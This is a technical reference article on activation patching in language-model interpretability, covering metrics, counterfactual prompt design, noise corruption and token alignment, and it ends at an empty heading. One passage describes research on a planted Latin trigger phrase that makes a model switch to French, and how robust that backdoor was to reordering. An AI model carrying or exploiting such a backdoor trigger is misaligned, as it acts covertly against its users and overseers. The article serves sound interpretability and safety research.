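# How Prompt Design and Model Architecture Limit Causal Interventions in Language Models

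## What an intervention experiment does and when it is valid

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a language model contribute to a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves some of the numbers it computes internally, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites the matching numbers with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part influenced it. The technique is standard in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

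Much of the interest in the field comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that researchers hope knowing how models work will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour, but that it is unclear whether present methods can do this. It therefore matters a good deal whether a patching experiment shows what the experimenter thinks it shows.

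### Inside a decoder-only transformer

Most current text generators, including GPT-2 and Llama, are decoder-only transformers. They take input as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A single word can span several tokens, and models may split the same word differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token has a numbered position in the prompt. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then updates that vector through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers at every position.

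A layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from the vectors at some positions to the vector at another. The MLP works on one position at a time, with no input from the others. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there, and this running total is the residual stream. With normalisation left out, the stream at position $i$ after $L$ layers is

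$$x_i = e_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a_i^l + m_i^l \right)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding, $a_i^l$ the output of the attention block in layer $l$ and $m_i^l$ the output of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that the attention term is itself a sum with one entry for each head. This is why it makes sense to patch a single head: its contribution is a separate term, and a researcher can swap that term and leave the rest of the sum alone.

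Attention in these models is causally masked, so a head can draw on its own position and earlier ones but not later ones. If two prompts are identical up to some token, their internal states before that token are identical too, so copying one of those states from one prompt to the other changes nothing. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at that position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

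### The three runs

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) introduce the method with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the counterfactual prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations, for instance the output of every attention head at every position.
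2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that point then recomputes from the altered value.

Here the activation comes from the clean run, called the source run, and goes into the run on the Colosseum prompt, called the target run. If the third run produces "Paris", the activation carried the information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every head, or for every layer and position, and plot the results as a map.

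Some points on the map are trivial. Copy the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer, and the output will match the clean run exactly, since the logits depend on nothing else. Copy the embeddings of the whole landmark name, and the target run simply becomes the clean run. The informative results lie between these extremes, where the experiment can show at which depth and position the model handles the landmark. (The example also assumes that "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" take the same number of tokens, which depends on the model.)

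A patch can only carry over what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them will pick out components that deal with who the person is. Components that register that the answer should be a country, or that the sentence concerns a political leader, behave alike in both runs, so patching will miss them even though they may well be essential to the answer.

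### Measuring the effect

Write $r$ for the right answer on the clean prompt ("Paris") and $r'$ for a chosen wrong one ("Rome"). The simplest measure is the probability $P(r)$, with the patching effect being its rise from the counterfactual run to the patched run. The alternative that most circuit studies rely on is the logit difference,

$$LD = \text{Logit}(r) - \text{Logit}(r')$$

and Zhang and Nanda, following earlier work, normalise it by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

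$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

For example, if the clean run has a logit difference of 4, the counterfactual run −2, and the patched run 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch closed half the gap between the two original runs. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's logit difference. The effect can also fall outside this range. A patched logit difference of −3 would give about −0.17, which indicates that the patch pushed the output further from "Paris".

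The same run gives a different result when measured in probabilities. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" share all the probability between them. Then $P(\text{Paris})$ is 0.98 in the clean run, 0.12 in the counterfactual run and 0.73 in the patched run, so the patch closes 71% of the gap. If a second component adds another 3 to the logit difference, taking it from 1 to 4, the probability rises by only 0.25, although the same contribution from the first component raised it by 0.61. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. Logit differences suit the architecture better because each component adds a term to the residual stream, and (normalisation aside) each term adds a fixed amount to the logit difference.

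Probability also cannot fall below zero, so measuring it can miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, two heads are known to lower the score of the correct name. The counterfactual run already gave that name an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03, and a head's effect had to reach about −0.027 to count as detected. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and was missed, but Zhang and Nanda detected both when they measured the logit difference instead.

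The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise just because the wrong answer's logit falls. If a patch damages the model so that "Paris" and "Rome" end up with equal logits, the logit difference becomes 0. In the invented example that counts as an effect of 0.33, even though the patch transferred no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics in every experiment, since the metrics take almost no compute compared with the model runs. Where the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

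A small denominator can also make the normalised effect misleading. If the clean and counterfactual runs differ by only 0.2, a stray change of 0.1 looks like half the behaviour. This can easily happen when the model does not reliably answer the prompts correctly. GPT-2 XL, for example, was right on just 49% of Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoid the problem by keeping only prompt pairs that the model answers correctly with an absolute logit difference above 1.

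### Restoring and inserting

The procedure above puts a clean activation into a counterfactual run to test whether that activation is enough, in that context, to restore the clean answer. A researcher can also put a counterfactual activation into the clean run to test whether the clean answer depends on the component. The literature calls the first procedure "denoising" and the second "noising". These names are unfortunate because neither operation has to involve random noise.

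Restoring a clean activation in the counterfactual run and inserting a counterfactual activation into the clean run can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with small logical circuits. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not bring the behaviour back, because B still has its counterfactual activation, but inserting a counterfactual A into the clean run breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but inserting a counterfactual A has no effect, because the clean B is still sufficient.

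Their longer example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts consist of random words. Inserting counterfactual values shows that the embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Restoring clean values one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the effects of the earlier components. Restoring only the head fails because the prompt still has a random word in place of "Peace".

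A null result, in which patching leaves the output unchanged, therefore does not establish that the patched component lacks the relevant information. Lincroft and colleagues, writing for newcomers, interpret such a result as a sign that the model encoded the information elsewhere. Alternatively, the component may hold the information but affect the output only together with another component, which the experimenter left in its counterfactual state.

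Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the asymmetry into a formula. When a researcher patches one component, the residual stream still carries the unpatched run's information around it to later layers, and those layers combine the two nonlinearly. Inserting measures the effect that restoring measures plus an interaction term:

$$INT = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{inserted}} + Y_{\text{counterfactual}}$$

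Here $Y$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. In the invented example, restoring the component raised the logit difference from −2 to 1, an effect of 3. Suppose that inserting its counterfactual value into the clean run lowers the logit difference only from 4 to 3, an effect of 1. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 3 − 2 = −2, which equals the second effect minus the first. As shares of the gap of 6 between the two runs, the effects are 0.5 for restoring the component and 0.17 for replacing it. If $Y$ is 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent, the interaction is +1 for the circuit that needs both components and −1 for the circuit that needs either, so the sign is a clue to how a component works with the rest.

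How much this matters depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations. They also compared how the two directions rank the attention heads of GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.996). On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the names already in the sentence, and 0.509 when it replaced them all with new ones. With new names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. These differences also limit how far Zhang and Nanda's findings generalize, since their experiments only restored clean activations, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

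### A working definition of validity

A patching experiment always produces a number. The following definition of when the number supports a causal claim about the model is this reference's own, though each condition has precedents in the literature. An intervention is valid for a claim if it meets three conditions:

1. Correspondence: the copied state corresponds to the state it replaces, coming from the same component and from a position with the same role in its prompt.
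2. Isolation: the prompt pair differs in the property that the claim names, and in nothing else that affects the measured output.
3. Ordinary states: the patched model stays near states that it normally reaches.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists four main risks for claims of this kind. One is patching several correlated variables together, which violates isolation. Another is producing hidden states unlike any the model normally has, which violates the condition on ordinary states. The other two are that several circuits implement the same behaviour and that the explanation fits only a narrow dataset. These two seem better treated as limits on what a valid experiment proves, because a patch can be sound in every respect and still miss a second circuit that implements the same behaviour.

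Careful design can mostly satisfy the correspondence and isolation conditions. The condition on ordinary states is harder to meet, because a patched state is by construction a mixture of two runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a circle. Suppose all natural states lie within distance $r$ of a centre. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a natural state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top edge gives a state at distance $r\sqrt{2}$, outside the circle. Replacing one head's output while leaving the others alone mixes states in a similar way. Copying a whole residual stream vector avoids the problem at that one position, but the vectors at other positions may be ones that would never occur alongside it in an ordinary run.

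Moving a state outside its natural range is often harmless, since later layers may not respond to the direction of the change. Grant and colleagues also built a toy network in which it is harmful. They added the average difference between two classes to a state of class B, and the network switched to class A. In one of the two cases they worked through, the switch happened entirely through a hidden unit that was inactive on every natural input, so an experimenter would see the expected answer but learn nothing about how the network normally produces it.

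There is little evidence on how often this happens in real models, but what exists is mostly reassuring. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models, so they knew which interventions succeeded through them. Two common measures of how far a patched state lies from natural ones did little to distinguish these interventions from other successful ones, and on a task with gendered pronouns they did worse than guessing in all four models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units being active outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement did so for one method, which searches for a direction to patch after excluding the one that really carries the information. That method is more contrived than copying an activation. The check for out-of-range activity mostly examines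 units one by one, so it can miss an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. If the claim is only that changing an activation can make the model answer "Paris", it doesn't matter how the change produces that answer. All three conditions must hold to support the stronger claim that the model normally uses this activation to reach "Paris".

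Prompt design can make an intervention experiment invalid when unequal token counts pair unrelated positions, when a swap changes several properties at once, or when random noise replaces a real alternative prompt. Model architecture can also make it invalid, even with a perfect pair of prompts. Normalisation rescales a copied vector by a factor that depends on what else is at that position in the target run, so the same numbers can have a larger or smaller effect than they had in the source run.

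## Choosing what the counterfactual prompt changes

A patch carries over only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on that prompt reflect that the sentence is in English, concerns the Colosseum, and states a location. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model tracks the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark. Patching between two longer versions of the prompt, one ending in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", locates where the model determines which fact about the Colosseum to retrieve. A researcher could run all of these experiments on the same components of the same model and get different but correct results each time.

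### One sentence and its counterfactuals

Indirect object identification shows how fine these distinctions can be. The prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers label "Mary" IO, for indirect object, and the two occurrences of "John" S1 and S2, for subject. To answer correctly, the model has to detect that one name occurs twice and produce the other.

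Heimersheim and Nanda list what researchers can trace by changing the names in different ways. The table below follows their list and adds the correct answer for each changed sentence.

| Change | Names in order (originally John, Mary, John) | Right answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names in the same pattern | John, Alice, John | Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
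| | Alice, Mary, Alice | Mary | |
| | Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | |
| Repeat the other name | John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the IO, and its position |
| Exchange the names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the IO, with its position fixed |
| Break the repetition | John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| | Alice, Mary, John | None | |
| Change every name | Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All the components involved |

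(Heimersheim and Nanda describe the exchange as one that leaves the subject and the indirect object unchanged. In their example, though, the subject goes from John to Mary, and that is why the answer changes.)

The answer column matters because the normalised effect divides by the gap between the two unpatched runs. With "Alice, Mary, Alice", the right answer is still "Mary", so any gap in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" arises mostly because "John" is missing from the sentence. That pair may be suitable for finding where the model stores the first name, but it needs a different metric.

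### Narrow pairs for exploring, wide pairs for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploratory work, when the researcher does not yet know which components matter. If the two prompts differ in only one respect, it is easier to tell what each component tracks. Small changes also reduce two problems with changing one activation at a time. Restoring a single clean activation often has little effect because so much else in the run is still wrong, and inserting a single counterfactual activation into a clean run easily breaks the answer. In their imaginary circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", they suggest replacing only "Nobel" in one set of prompts and only "Peace" in another, to show which component depends on which word.

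*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses narrow pairs to study whether models plan rhymes ahead. In one pair, the opening lines differ only in whether they end with "bliss" or "joy". When a state from the "joy" run was copied into the "bliss" run, a Qwen3 model continued with "until they all became a toy". The two words are close in meaning, so a change of rhyme is easy to attribute. But this example is weak evidence of planning, because the state came from layer 1 at the position of the last word, and patching there is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. A more informative result is that patching the line break, where a plan for the next line might sit, had no detectable effect in any model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though this result rests on five pairs of words.

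To confirm a circuit, by contrast, researchers need counterfactual prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. They insert activations from these prompts into everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives. A narrow pair makes this test too easy. If the counterfactual changes only S2, every state before S2 is identical in the two runs, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A circuit that omitted every component that works on the first two names would still pass, because overwriting those components would change nothing. Changing every name makes their activations differ, so the test exposes the omission.

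The MIB benchmark scores circuits in this way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the benchmark fixes one counterfactual for each input so that all entrants face the same test. This makes the scores comparable, but only for that choice of counterfactual. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, instead lets the researcher rescore a circuit under other changes. Some of these change the answer, such as swapping a person or place for another of the same type, or reversing who does what to whom. Others, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant extra sentence, do not change it. For each change, the library reports the new score as a fraction of the original, which stays close to 1 if the circuit is robust.

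An answer-preserving change is useful in that test but not for finding the circuit. If both runs lead to the same answer, there is no difference in the answer to explain by patching between them. *CircuitKIT* warns users who supply prompt pairs with the same answer.

### Noise against a real alternative prompt

A researcher can corrupt the original prompt instead of writing a second one. Gaussian noising, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study factual recall, keeps the text and adds random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Symmetric token replacement swaps those tokens for similar ones of equal token length. Zhang and Nanda systematically compared the two methods, setting the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

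For factual recall they built 145 pairs, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of", and used each prompt as both the clean and the corrupted one. (The paper's main text gives 49% as GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these prompts, but an appendix gives it as the average probability of the correct token.) They then restored the clean MLP activations at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' claim that early-to-middle MLP layers recall facts. The peak was barely visible when they used the replacement prompt instead. The peak with noise was 2 to 5 times as high as with replacement, depending on how many layers they patched together. Patching one layer at a time gave a weak peak or none under either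 method.

Zhang and Nanda do not claim that noise exaggerates. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), replacement gave the sharper concentration, by up to a factor of four, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. The methods also remove different information. Swapping Wagner, a baseball player, for Shula, an American football coach, leaves intact the model's computations about sportsmen in general, while noise damages them too. Some of the extra height under noise could come from components that respond the same way to both names, which replacement cannot detect.

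The evidence that noise does something unnatural comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads that do the task. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts and corrupted only S2, the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to it. They then looked at the name movers, three heads that attend to a name from the last position and copy it into the output.

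- On clean prompts, the name movers paid the indirect object an average attention of 0.58. Replacement preserved this pattern with the two names exchanging roles. Under noise the attention was split, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject.
- A separate group, the S-inhibition heads, largely determines what the name movers do. Restoring the clean values of these heads recovered the full logit difference after replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49).
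- One head in the first layer normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. Noise largely destroyed its attention pattern, and patching then made it look harmful.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise puts the model off distribution, but they call their evidence tentative. The split attention is the weakest part of that evidence. If the model cannot read S2, nothing in the prompt indicates which of the two people is giving the milk, so we would expect its attention to split between them. A sentence with "Alice" as the third name might well produce the same split without any noise. The 0.49 is harder to explain this way, because the restored heads should supply the missing information, yet the name movers still did not return to normal.

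Noise also gave messier results than replacement on two further tasks. The first used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 45, and replacement changed the 45 to 01. With logit difference as the metric, each method identified five helpful heads in GPT-2 small, three of them the same. Noise also marked three heads as harmful that replacement did not. Zhang and Nanda describe the maps from noise as hard to read and those from replacement as clearly localised. Four of the five heads from replacement also appear in earlier studies of the task. The second task used Python documentation in a four-layer model. Noise was again messier, although both methods ranked the same two heads as most important.

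### Which tokens to change

Corrupting S2 had not identified most of the name movers, even though these heads write the answer directly. Zhang and Nanda therefore repeated the experiment, leaving S2 unchanged and corrupting the other two names, either with noise or by swapping in two unrelated names. The counts below use the logit difference. A head counts as found if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

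| Tokens changed | Method | Name movers found (of 3) | S-inhibition heads found (of 4) | Harmful heads found (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Replacement | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| S2 | Noise | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| S1 and IO | Replacement | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| S1 and IO | Noise | 3 | 0 | 2 |

With this metric, the choice of tokens mattered far more than the choice between noise and replacement. Zhang and Nanda's explanation fits Heimersheim and Nanda's list. Replacing S2 with the indirect object changes which name is the answer, so patching traces the signal that selects a name. Changing S1 and the IO while keeping their positions changes the names themselves, so patching finds the heads that handle names as content. Both experiments were needed to find both groups, and Zhang and Nanda advise trying several token choices when a prompt has more than one key token.

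Whether a head is found also depends on the threshold, which rises with the spread of effects across heads. A few very large effects can therefore exclude a head with a moderate effect, so a head marked "not found" in the table may still have an effect.

Later studies have followed the advice to vary the corruption. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines how models count the letters in a word. It reports separate patching experiments that corrupt the word, the letter, or both, in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

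Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, measured how much the choice alters the resulting circuit. They studied protein language models, whose tokens are amino acids. The task is to fill in a hidden amino acid inside a segment that occurs twice in the protein, which the model can do by consulting the other copy. The counterfactual corrupts that other copy, and they compared four ways of doing so in detail:

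- replacing every amino acid with its closest biochemical relative,
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones,
- shuffling the segment,
- masking it entirely.

Replacement with close relatives gave the smallest circuits for a given level of performance. Other methods produced largely the same core plus extra components, and circuits found with one counterfactual performed comparably when tested with another. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects the circuit's size more than the mechanism it reveals.

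This is more reassuring than Zhang and Nanda's result, but the two are compatible. All four protein corruptions remove the same property, the match between the two copies. Corrupting S2 and corrupting the other names remove different ones. The protein result suggests that researchers can worry less about how they destroy a property once they have settled which property to destroy. (The protein models are also not decoder-only, and each amino acid takes exactly one token, which makes replacement unusually easy.)

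### How the counterfactual limits the metric

The choice of counterfactual also limits how much a metric can change. When Zhang and Nanda replaced S2, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, which is why the probability metric detected only one of the two harmful heads. When they added noise to S2 instead, the average probability was 0.13 and the metric detected both heads. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the average probability was 0.0005 and the metric detected neither head, though the logit difference could still detect them.

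Dividing by a tiny probability causes the opposite problem, inflating a patch's score. In their study of arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues used a metric with a term that divides the rise in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the counterfactual run. A patch that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.011 scores 10 on this term, while the same increase from 0.13 to 0.14 scores about 0.08. Zhang and Nanda found very pronounced peaks with this metric under replacement, which they attribute to the small denominator. The inflation was much smaller under noise, which usually left the right answer with a non-negligible probability.

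The choice of metric and corruption method can change where a fact appears to be stored. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of patching MLPs at the last token of the subject and divided by the sum at the subject's middle tokens. With replacement, the ratio was 4.33 measured in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77, respectively. The claim that models recall facts at the last subject token therefore looks strong with replacement and probability but fails with noise and logit difference.

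Noise also complicates the logit difference, because a noised prompt has no right answer of its own to subtract. For the wrong answer, Zhang and Nanda used the one from the matching replacement prompt. The gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences can also change sign with the type of corruption. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a physics network that classifies sprays of particles. Its clean logit difference was lower than the corrupted one when the corruption kept the inputs realistic, but higher with Gaussian noise at every strength tried. Because this gap is the denominator of the normalised effect, the scores from the two methods could not be compared. The paper recommends realistic corruptions by default. It suggests that other physics models trained on tightly distributed data may behave the same way, but whether language models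 do is a separate question.

### Keeping syntax, template and answer format fixed

A patch can carry over any difference between the prompts, including unintended ones. Suppose the counterfactual for "The Colosseum is in" were "Tourists who visit the Louvre are in". If a patch changed the answer to "Paris", it might have carried over information about the landmark, the sentence structure, or both. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general rule that the counterfactual should remove the relevant information and leave the rest of the prompt as similar as possible.

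Even two phrasings that mean the same to a human reader can lead the model to use different components. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups that shared almost no circuit connections with each other, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Wu and colleagues found the same dependence on templates in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can test every phrasing.

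A lack of overlap isn't enough to support that conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) held the task and template fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits with different structures can therefore do the same computation. This may not hold when the templates differ instead of the token frequency. Running the circuit from one group of templates on prompts from the other would test this.

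This dispute hardly matters for the design of a single experiment. Both prompts in a pair should come from the same template, and it makes sense to report results for each template before averaging, since averaging can hide differences between templates. For example, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models decide to cite a source, restricts patching to examples with one structural template in which one run clearly prefers an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and the other clearly prefers a full stop, which ends the sentence.

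The answer format needs the same care, because the logit difference compares two particular tokens at one position. If one prompt leads to "Paris" and the other to "the city of Rome", the comparison partly measures phrasing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) avoids this by adding the same list of permitted answers to both prompts. "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" each come with an instruction to choose from France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or unknown. The order of the list should stay fixed, since otherwise a patch could carry the position of the right option instead of the country. However, the list puts both answers in the prompt, so the experiment covers both how the model recalls a fact and how it selects from a list.

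A well-matched counterfactual can still fail to change the model's behaviour, and only running the model will show this. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* studies a planted three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. The paper reports that the phrase works 98.9% of the time in its original order. Reordering the words keeps the same tokens and the same length, but four of the five other orders still triggered French at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal did so 69.8% of the time. The researchers had to scramble the individual tokens, breaking up the words themselves.

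Filtering catches such cases. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models close nested parentheses, keeps a counterfactual prompt only if the model, when run on it, scores that prompt's answer above the original prompt's answer. *CircuitKIT* automates a longer list of checks, including whether the answers are single tokens, whether the model gets enough of the prompts right, and whether the logit difference changes clearly between the two runs. But after filtering, the results describe only prompts on which the model behaves as intended, and its errors may come from other components.

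### Where no analogous token exists

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible and accept noise when the tokens cannot be aligned or have no natural counterpart. Long free text is the clearest case, because a whole passage has no obvious token-for-token substitute. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studies how models weigh information from different sources, using passages in which an analyst presents a method and a numerical claim. The paper adds noise to the passage's embeddings, averages over 10 random draws, and restores clean activations one layer and one prompt region at a time, measuring the first digit of the model's own estimate. It also caps the most extreme results, because in some conditions the noise barely moved the estimate, which brought the denominator of those results close to zero.

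Noise automatically keeps the number of tokens unchanged, and the researcher does not have to pick one alternative out of many. It also targets everything the passage conveys, which is appropriate if the claim is about the passage as a whole.

The strength of the noise is still hard to choose. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still recover the correct answer when the noise is slightly weaker than usual, which leaves nothing to restore. Too much noise may damage abilities unrelated to the question. Averaging over draws makes the result less random but does not correct a badly chosen strength, so a researcher who has to use noise should at least try several strengths.

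Researchers still use noise where replacement looks feasible. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. It measures a logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda advise, but corrupts the subject of each fact with noise at three standard deviations, although another subject could often replace it. The paper selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another, which guards against picking a layer that stood out by chance. It does not guard against an effect of the noise itself, because the noise is present in both sets. Repeating the second test with replaced subjects would address that.

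## Matching token counts and token boundaries

Two prompts with the same number of words often have different numbers of tokens. "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" both have four words, but if the tokeniser splits "Louvre" and "Colosseum" into different numbers of tokens, the words after the landmark fall at different positions in the two prompts. Word length is also a poor guide to token count, because tokenisers mostly give single tokens to strings that are frequent in text, so a long common word can have fewer tokens than a short rare one.

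### Copying by position number

If a tokeniser splits "Louvre" into "Lou" and "vre" but keeps "Colosseum" whole, the source prompt has five tokens and the target prompt has four.

| Position | Source run | Target run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | Lou | Colosseum |
| 3 | vre | is |
| 4 | is | in |
| 5 | in | |

Copying position 3 to position 3 writes the state of "vre" over the state of "is". After the early layers, the state at "vre" probably represents the whole name, so the target run contains the Colosseum at position 2 and the Louvre at position 3. If the last token attends to position 3, the answer may move towards "Paris". The map will then show a strong effect at "is", even if the model normally stores no information about the landmark there.

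Copying position 2 can cause the opposite error. It replaces the state of "Colosseum" with that of "Lou", which cannot reflect the "vre" that follows. The patch removes information about Rome without adding any about Paris, which can make the landmark's position look unimportant. Copying position 4 puts the state of "is" where the target run predicts its next token. If the state is copied after the last layer, the model predicts what follows "The Louvre is", which could be "a" or "located".

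Software does not always catch mismatched token counts. *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) shows the patching code of TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library. For each position in the target prompt, the code copies the source state at the same position, without comparing the prompts' lengths. The file includes only a note that equal token counts help "a lot". With the five-token source and the four-token target, patching one position at a time runs normally and produces a plausible-looking map. Swapping the source and target stops the run with an error, because the four-token source has no position 5.

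### What still differs when words are paired by role

A researcher can instead copy "vre" to "Colosseum", "is" to "is" and "in" to "in". This is much better, but the paired states still differ in three ways that have nothing to do with landmarks:

- Absolute position: "is" stands at position 4 in the source and position 3 in the target.
- Distance between tokens: "in" is four tokens after "The" in the source and three in the target.
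- Number of earlier tokens: "in" can attend to five tokens in the source, including itself, and four in the target. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives "The" a weight of 0.20 in the source and 0.25 in the target.

How much the absolute position matters depends on how the model encodes it. GPT-2 uses learned position embeddings, which means that it adds a trained vector for each position number to the token's own vector:

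$$e_i = t_i + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the token's vector and $p_i$ is the vector for position $i$. A residual stream state copied from position 4 to position 3 can therefore still contain $p_4$, and later heads that select tokens by position may attend to the wrong one.

Llama and Qwen models use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Each attention head computes a query vector for the token that is attending and a key vector for every token that it can attend to, and the dot product of the two determines the attention. Rotary encoding divides these vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position $m$, a key at position $n$ and a pair that turns by $\theta$ per position, the contribution to the dot product is

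$$(R_{m\theta}\, q) \cdot (R_{n\theta}\, k) = q \cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\, k$$

where $R$ is a rotation by the angle in its subscript. Only the distance $n - m$ affects the result.

If a researcher copies a residual stream state to a new position in such a model, the next layer computes a key from it and rotates that key by the new position. However, a key that the researcher saved after rotation keeps its old position. Suppose the key of "is" comes from position 4 and goes into position 3 of the target run. The query from "in", at position 4, then meets it at distance 0 instead of 1. For a pair that turns by one radian per position, with $q$ and $k$ pointing the same way and of length 1, the contribution rises from cos 1 ≈ 0.54 to 1. Pairs that turn slowly barely change. Saving keys before rotation avoids the problem, so it is worth checking which version the software stores. (Rotary encoding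 does not rotate value vectors, which hold the content that a head copies.)

Even in a rotary model, a copied state reflects its original context, because attention in earlier layers depended on the number of tokens in the source prompt and the distances between them. Prompts with equal token counts and identical token boundaries avoid all of these differences. Where that is impossible, researchers can map positions between corresponding landmarks in the text, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does with amounts and times.

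### How early layers assemble split words

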